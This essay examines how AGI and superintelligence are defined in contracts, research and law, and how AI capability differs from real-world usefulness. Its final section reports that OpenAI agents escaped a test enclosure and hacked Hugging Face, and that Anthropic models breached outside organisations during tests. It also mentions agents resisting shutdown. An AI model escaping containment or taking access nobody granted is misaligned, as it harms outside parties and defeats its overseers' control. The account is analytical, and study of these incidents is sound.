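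Suppose a town spends £60 million a year on bookkeeping and £40 million on nursing. A new AI outperforms people at all the bookkeeping and none of the nursing. That is 60% of the town's economically valuable work, so the AI counts as AGI if "most" means more than half. Competition then cuts the price of bookkeeping by 90%. If the town needs no more bookkeeping than before, it now spends £6 million on bookkeeping and still £40 million on nursing. The AI now outperforms people at only 13% of the work by value, so it no longer counts as AGI, even though its abilities haven't changed.

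The result depends on how people respond to the lower price. If the price falls to a fraction p of its old level and the town buys q times as much bookkeeping, the AI's share is

60pq / (60pq + 40)

With p = 0.1 and q = 1, this gives the 13%. If the town buys ten times as much bookkeeping, the share stays at 60%. Whether the AI still counts as AGI would then depend on how much bookkeeping the town buys.

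Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation, and they solve it by pricing a fixed basket of goods. The charter could likewise refer to the work that people were paid for in 2018. That would fix the target, but the result would depend heavily on the year chosen. Most working Americans farmed in 1800, and machines now do most of what those farmers did far faster than any person. If the charter referred to the work of 1800, today's machines would already come close to meeting its definition, but they would fall short on autonomy because tractors usually have drivers.

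### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached legal consequences to AGI for nearly seven years. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", in a statement quoted by Willison. According to The Decoder, the clause was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. Futurism writes that some Microsoft executives reportedly considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company was far behind in AI and agreed to it anyway.

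OpenAI later explained that its six-member non-profit board would decide when it had attained AGI. According to OpenAI's wording, quoted by VentureBeat, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI but would still apply to older models. Press reports often describe the clause more broadly, as cutting Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. The 2023 profit test added "sufficient AGI" as another way to end Microsoft's exclusive rights.

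The clause became a serious problem in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business and Microsoft withheld it while trying to get rid of the clause. By then the chief executives disagreed about how near AGI was, with Sam Altman suggesting that it was in sight and Nadella calling such talk hype. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, whom Futurism cites, OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that beat an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would have been far from able to do most economically valuable work. The two companies also considered replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" in the contract, which would have postponed the dispute without clarifying the term.

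OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement that October. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but they did not say what the definition was.

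Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from this that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder reported the same. Tech Trenches quotes Greg Brockman telling reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

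| | Original terms, as reported | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Does not cover AGI | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Apply only to technology before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

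Courts often apply vague words in contracts, such as "reasonable" or "material". They can draw on many earlier cases, and the party that benefits from a word doesn't usually get to rule on it. For AGI there were no earlier cases, and the original terms left the decision to the board of the company that stood to gain from it. The expert panel fixed that conflict of interest, but it would still have had no earlier cases to draw on. It would have had to apply a definition that nobody outside the companies had seen, with billions of dollars depending on the result.

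At each stage the companies made their agreements depend less on the disputed term "AGI" and more on something easier to check: first a sum of money, then a panel, and finally dates and a cap on payments. The October agreement also set limits on computing power for Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI had declared it. Those limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

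The clause probably also affected what people were willing to say. If the October terms had still applied in September 2026, Brockman's remark that he personally thought "we're there" could have started an argument about whether OpenAI still owed Microsoft a share of its revenue. He made it 129 days after the companies removed that risk. The timing, which Tech Trenches emphasizes, doesn't prove that the money changed his mind, since Astra was also much better than its predecessors. Still, once a word has legal consequences, we learn less about a system when people with money at stake apply that word to it.

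OpenAI's charter still commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, for example one with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If Astra is AGI, no rival can build it first, so the promise has presumably lapsed. If it isn't, someone has to judge how close a rival is to a goal that OpenAI's own leaders define loosely. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the April amendment, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

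The companies gained certainty by removing AGI from their contract, but they gave up the clause's purpose, which was to tie Microsoft's licence to how powerful the technology is. The licence now depends on a date, which is easy to check. If OpenAI builds something in 2029 that everyone agrees is AGI, Microsoft will still have a licence to it.

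## What superintelligence means

A definition of "superintelligence", like one of AGI, has to specify which tasks count and which people the machine is compared with. It also has to specify how far the machine must surpass those people, and in what way.

### Beyond which people, and by how much?

Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. The definition leaves much open, but he describes three forms such an intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster. At ten thousand times our speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing one. A quality superintelligence thinks better than we do, roughly as we think better than chimpanzees, so it could understand things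 that no number of people would.

"Humans" in this definition could mean an average person, the best expert in each field, or everyone working together. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most mental tasks. It requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts in virtually all domains of human activity. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, a superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The date matters because experts with better technology might build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

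With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of expert work, which the machine must beat within a year. This leaves a very large gap between AGI and superintelligence. A system as good as a typical expert in every field would fall into this gap. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system is arguably a kind of superintelligence too, but don't give it a separate name. DeepMind's earlier "Superhuman" level, which requires a system to beat every individual, also falls into this gap.

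They also considered a higher standard, by which a system is superintelligent if it does as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They rejected this partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if nobody could improve the system's answers, people would still have to ask it for things they found worthwhile.

A chess engine would beat the world champion, and probably any committee of grandmasters, but both definitions exclude it because it can only play chess.

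A million fast copies of an average office worker are much harder to classify. If each copy works fifty times as fast as a person, together they do 50 million years of work in a year, or 250 times as much as those 20,000 experts do in ten. They could easily clear a country's backlog of tax returns. It is less obvious that they could outdo the best mathematician. Numbers help if the copies can divide the work, or if they can recognise a right answer when one of them stumbles on it. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed is

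1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower. If no copy is capable of finding the proof, the number of copies doesn't matter. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet, even though strong young players advised them.

It also matters whether the copies can learn. A million copies that never improve would just be a very large workforce. But a worker who could fit fifty years of study into one year would probably not stay average for long. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital systems can also copy their memories exactly and share what they learn, so one copy could study tax law and pass that knowledge on to the rest. A million copies that learn in this way might well become a superintelligence by either definition.

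An AI that outperforms every scientist but can't run a household would probably not meet either definition. "Virtually every" might allow for this failure if it affected only one domain among hundreds. But a parent who gets three children fed and to school on time has to plan around interruptions, settle arguments and notice what has run out. Many jobs need the same skills, so a system without them would probably fail in many other domains too. It could still transform medicine or weapons design.

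### The Legg-Hutter measure

These standards all compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to measure intelligence without that comparison. They began with an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
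- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chance can play a part, as long as a computer could work out the odds.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so it is small for simple environments and large for complicated ones.
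- Σ means that we add up the results for every such environment.
- Υ, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of K(μ). There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same weight would not produce a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well, but gives 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to bet on the simpler pattern and want the measure to reward agents that do.

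Suppose there were only two environments: a button game that takes 3 bits to describe, and a maze that takes 5. (Realistic descriptions would be much longer.) The game has a weight of 1/8 and the maze a weight of 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0:

Υ(A) = 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116

Υ(B) = 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.094

A therefore counts as more intelligent, although B has the higher unweighted average. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score when all environments are included. Chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Even a crude program that records which actions bring rewards would score higher.

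Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because nobody can calculate K in general. To be sure a program is the shortest one that does a job, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. There are also infinitely many environments, so a real test could only sample them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more computing brings an estimate closer to the true value, but we can't generally tell how close it is.

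K also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very intelligent agents, but admit nobody has found an elegant solution.

The choice of weights is more controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One odd consequence of the weights is that an agent's success or failure at running a hospital would barely affect its score, because a faithful description of a hospital would need an enormous program. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. Without a score for people, we can't mark human level on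 the scale, let alone a level far above it.

The scale also has no natural breaks. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score, and every score between AIXI's and a random agent's is possible. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and then always behaves like A or always like B, depending on the result, has an expected score halfway between theirs, about 0.105. Changing the odds of the coin could produce any other score between 0.094 and 0.116.

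So we can't use the measure to decide where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Marcus Hutter, accept this. They use the measure to argue that intelligence is a continuum, but draw the line by comparing AI with groups of human experts. They also suspect that AI may bring a series of transformations rather than one big step when AGI arrives.

### Does it have to be a single agent?

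Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that superhuman abilities could come from a collection of AI services rather than from the single agent with its own goals that people often imagine. AI developers mostly build services, such as ones that translate documents or design chips. Each service gets a limited task and budget, and it stops when the task is done. If AI also automates the development of new services, the collection could eventually do anything people ask of it at a superhuman level, even though no part of it has long-term goals.

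To plan a railway, for example, one service might propose routes, others might estimate costs and look for faults, and people would choose between the results. Drexler thought this arrangement would be feasible and also safer. A single agent with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, while a service that only has to produce a cost estimate by Friday has much less reason to resist.

The main reply is that competition favours agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an agent will outperform a tool because it can choose what to look up, calculate or try next. Customers also don't want to approve every step. A railway company that let an AI run the whole project would probably finish before a rival whose engineers carried results from one service to another. Once engineers connect a planning service to others that act and check the results, the combination may pursue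 a goal for months, much as a single agent would.

Drexler thought people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building agents, though he didn't deny that they could build them. Since then companies have built general models and sold agents based on them, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* mentions incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. The reply has held up better than Drexler's proposal as a prediction of what the industry would do. But his conceptual point that how much a system can do is separate from whether it is one agent still stands. Genewein and colleagues likewise allow for a superintelligence made of millions of copies.

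### Superintelligence in public statements and law

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The accompanying text describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". But the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". An AI that narrowly beat everyone at 60% of tasks would meet the second definition but not the first. The difference hardly matters in a petition, because people sign to show which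 policy direction they favour and no court has to apply the wording.

The definition of superintelligence would matter a great deal in a criminal law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Neither bill has become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test only requires a system to equal people, and the summary doesn't specify which people. A system that matched the average office worker would probably qualify, and prosecutors could argue that some systems already on sale do too. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence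 ban* describes the definition differently, as AI that surpasses humans across most fields.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a narrower definition a year earlier in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It also uses "match or exceed", but across "most domains or tasks", and it adds two conditions. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, and it must potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control and pose unprecedented risks to humanity. The second condition makes danger part of the definition, so if a developer could show that its system would stay under control, the system wouldn't count as superintelligent, however far it exceeded people. The definition matters less here because the bill would not ban superintelligence. It would set up a testing programme to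 help Congress judge whether superintelligence was close and what to do about it, with nationalisation among the options.

Congress has passed a law that mentions AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces part of the annual defence act, which uses "artificial general intelligence" four times. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. An earlier Senate bill had put the term in the committee's name, according to Congress Docket's *119 s 2604*. The committee studies where AI is heading and what adversaries might do with it, so it doesn't need a precise definition. The law would need one if it required the military to start or stop something when AGI arrived.

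The White House uses "superintelligence" most broadly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives announced a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times describes it as a one-page document in which companies are asked to monitor their most advanced models and have outsiders check their safeguards, and reports no definition of "Super Intelligence". The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, explains that the new term for now has the same meaning as AI in federal law. That meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which probably includes chess engines.

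The order doesn't bind companies, but Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes Trump promising in late November that the head of the financial regulator would soon make the term mandatory. The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. Days before the order, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

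Applied to the three test cases, the definitions give very different answers:

| Definition | Chess engine | A million fast copies of an average worker | Outperforms all scientists but can't run a household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No | Only if speed and numbers make up for ordinary thinking | Probably not |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Only if they beat large groups of experts | Probably not |
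| Hardin | No | Only if they beat the best people at most tasks | Only if science makes up most mental tasks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | No | Yes, if they are also autonomous and could escape control | Probably not |
| Sanders and Casar | No | Yes, and one copy may be enough | Probably |
| Trump's order | Probably | Yes | Yes |

### Is the word still useful?

Helen Toner, who called AGI a fuzzy cloud, thought "superintelligence" could still indicate a direction because it was so far off. *From AGI to ASI* supports her view. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI might move beyond human level: larger versions of present systems, new kinds of system, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. They then ask what might slow each one down. Researchers can investigate these questions without agreeing exactly where superintelligence begins.

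Politicians have lowered the standard for "superintelligence" before anyone has shown that a system meets the stricter definitions. Trump's renaming may do less lasting damage than it seems to, because readers can replace "Super Intelligence" with "AI" in a government document without losing any meaning. The bills are a more serious problem because their sponsors use "superintelligence" for a level of ability that many researchers would call AGI.

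The sponsors do have a reason to set the standard low. If a superintelligence could overpower its makers, a ban that applied only once a system had outperformed 20,000 experts would come too late. But if Sanders and Casar want to stop companies at human level to prevent superintelligence, they could ban human-level AI under that name and give the danger of superintelligence as the reason. Voters and developers would then have a better idea of what the law forbids, although a court would still have to decide which humans "human-level" refers to.

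## Why capability and utility come apart, and how far

A ban on AI above a certain level of ability assumes that something important changes at that level. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think AGI is such a level, however we define it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the world. In a follow-up for AI Snake Oil, *AGI is not a milestone*, they conclude that businesses and governments have no reason to change their plans if a company declares it has built AGI.

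### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. Firms had to turn the new technology into useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and governments had to change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. Their September 2025 guide to their views, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the early stages with language models, the code editors that companies build on them, and the people who make simple apps with those editors.

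Each stage can only move so fast, and a better model may do little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though this is widely known to be costly.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish deployment, which is making a model available, from diffusion, which is people using it. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Most doctors in an American survey said they used AI, but many meant tasks such as typing up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

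The thinking models also show that a barrier to use can disappear quickly. Use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably see this as proof that products matter as well as models. But the change took only one product update, because users didn't have to learn anything or ask anyone's permission.

They also think people who worry about the dangers of AGI often confuse capability with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Their example comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who prefers the term "powerful AI". His description starts with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, then moves on to acting on the internet, giving people directions, ordering materials and directing experiments. But a system can only order materials if someone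 gives it an account and a budget, which add to its power without making it more capable.

If people grant power to AI, they can also withhold it, however capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to withhold it, because an unsupervised AI that makes expensive mistakes is bad for business. They would add regulation where that incentive is too weak.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI becomes useful one domain at a time. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was already good at comparing products for a shopper, but nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task most people find easy. A bad booking wastes the fare, which matters more than the minute lost to a bad product suggestion. Each industry has to work out which mistakes matter and how to catch them, so turning a capable model into a dependable product may take much longer in some industries than in others.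 Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people disagreed about whether o3 was AGI partly because they had different domains in mind.

If all this is right, AI will never become useful or dangerous everywhere at once, and a declaration of AGI is no reason to act. Businesses should test AI on their own work before they rely on it. Governments should help people adopt it safely rather than launch a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Even American export controls on AI hardware look much less valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor think they delay China by a few months at most, which matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive and go mainly to the country that adopts AI best.

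Narayanan and Kapoor allow one possible exception. If AI could improve itself without limit, some effects might be sudden even if diffusion stayed slow, so they want early warning of self-improvement. But they point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bottlenecks outside the system would still hold it back, because no AI can remove them by improving its own design. They admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

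Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is broader than their premises support. Slow effects can still be a reason to act early. If a government expected machines to replace most lorry drivers over twenty years, it would want to know when a machine could first do the job, because people training as drivers are preparing for careers that last forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They plan to turn a project that compares AI agents into a warning system for when agents cross capability thresholds in particular domains, which they call necessary for real-world impact but not always sufficient. So they object to treating a single threshold, AGI, as decisive, not to using thresholds at all.

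### From more code to more software

GDPval and similar tests end when the AI submits its work, so they can't show whether anybody benefits from it. Software development is a good field for studying this, because programmers adopted AI early and each stage of their work leaves a record.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They didn't compare people from the same week because many developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, to agents that work on a task alone. With all of them combined, output rose as follows:

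| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The improvement is 180% when measured by commits but 30% when measured by finished releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure excludes agents that work alone, since they can't release software directly.

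Demirer and colleagues account for the pattern with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and extra code is a poor substitute for a person who checks it. If output at one stage rises to x times its old level and people work no harder, their best-fitting values imply that output at the next stage rises to

y = (0.75x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code to 3.28 times its old level. Applying the formula five times gives predicted multiples of 1.54, 1.30, 1.19, 1.13 and 1.09 for the later stages. The last figure is a predicted 9% increase in releases, and the actual increase was 10%. Under the formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

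The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues chose the model's values to match these data, and they call the model highly stylised. It does much worse with newer tools, predicting only about a third of the actual increase in pull requests for agents that write code alongside a developer. This is probably because these agents also do some of the work that autocomplete left to people. That is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. Human checking still limits the final output, but each generation of tools has needed a little less of it.

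More software does not mean more use, either. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before spring 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's store, Google's or the Chrome extension store. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Total use is also a demanding measure, since people have limited time to spend on their phones. And the app stores exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI may help most.

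### A company that told its engineers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such company, a mid-sized firm that makes customer support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

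Not all of that was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated a 46% increase. The company did not assign the tools at random, so keen developers may have adopted them just as they began to work differently. Using two stricter methods, they estimated average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

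Engineers can game a target like this by splitting one change into two. But the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The engineers apparently produced more, though He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the extra code was worth.

AI raised output by about 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022. In older projects output rose by 12%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. If usefulness varies this much between old and new code in one firm, we should expect it to vary even more between law, nursing and construction, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

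The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its old level but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reassuringly, the company did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that measure would miss many defects. The target counted only merged work, so it could not show that people were checking less of it.

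The company had to reorganise before it got most of the benefit, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but this took ten months rather than decades. He and his colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case, because its managers were keen on AI and set no limit on spending. A hospital that has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients will probably take much longer. Still, some firms can change very fast even if the economy changes slowly on average.

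### Is AI spreading quickly or slowly?

Census Bureau figures suggest that AI use is growing fairly steadily among American firms. The share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026. At that pace, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use AI, and a firm can use AI without changing much about how it works.

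AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would find this growth harder to dismiss than a count of people who have tried ChatGPT, because trying it is free, while these customers keep paying larger bills.

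However, customers' spending on AI doesn't measure what they gain from it, so AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than their customers' output. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold.

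The census and revenue figures are also consistent with each other if a minority of firms use AI very heavily, as programmers certainly do. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 5% of all commits to public projects on GitHub by early 2026, about a year after its release. AI's spread in programming has been much faster than electricity's. But software may be a poor guide to other industries, because programmers are used to new tools, can often test the result in seconds, and rarely need a regulator's approval.

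### Novices in a biology laboratory

A harmful use of AI also requires a person to turn an answer into a result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other half had only the internet. Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

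Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models like these outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, so the result is a clear example of high capability and low utility. The participants often couldn't get accurate answers from the models, particularly on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because much laboratory skill is manual.

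But the trial had only nine successes, too few to measure the effect precisely. The data are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish as the others to 2.6 times as likely. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped a little, but the trial doesn't show how much today's models would help.

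A small average benefit also matters more for a catastrophe than for a business. Suppose 1,000 people attempt something terrible, and each has one chance in 10,000 of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

If AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk of a disaster rises by more than three percentage points, to about 13%. An employer would hardly notice if the success rate on some task rose by the same factor, from 0.01% to 0.014%. The danger also doesn't depend on whether most people or firms ever learn to use AI well.

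### Agents that attacked other companies during tests

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its systems and stolen internal credentials. It described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which was still evaluating them when they hacked their way out (Kahn, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

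METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack independently. They estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). The investigators used AI to help read the records, which repeatedly left out evidence and made errors. They reached some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data.

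Later in July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that AI's benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But the harm at Hugging Face came while the agents' developer was still testing them, before there were any customers to supervise them or any slow adoption to delay them. The agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems by hacking, without anyone having decided to give it to them.

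Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI chose to run a very large number of agents, to set them hacking tasks, and to rely on an enclosure that failed to contain them. AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who blames the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the attack. She thinks that talk of machines going rogue suits OpenAI, because it makes the models sound impressive and the company blameless. On this account, the agents' power came from their surroundings, for which people remain responsible.

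Khlaaf may well be right about the engineering, but capability still made a difference. OpenAI was responsible for containing the model, but how strong the containment needed to be depended on what the model could do. A weaker model under the same containment would not have reached Hugging Face, however badly OpenAI had built it. When a system is good at hacking, part of its capability is the ability to take power that nobody has granted it.

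The incident also weakens the argument from incentives. A company loses sales when its AI makes mistakes for customers, but Hugging Face was not a customer in OpenAI's test. Narayanan and Kapoor did expect accidents. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and call for safety regulation where market forces are not enough. Market forces seem not to be enough for a company's internal tests, since an outsider can bear much of the damage.

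The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that complicated, tightly connected systems will eventually produce even without gross negligence. If the term fits, better engineering would make such escapes rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

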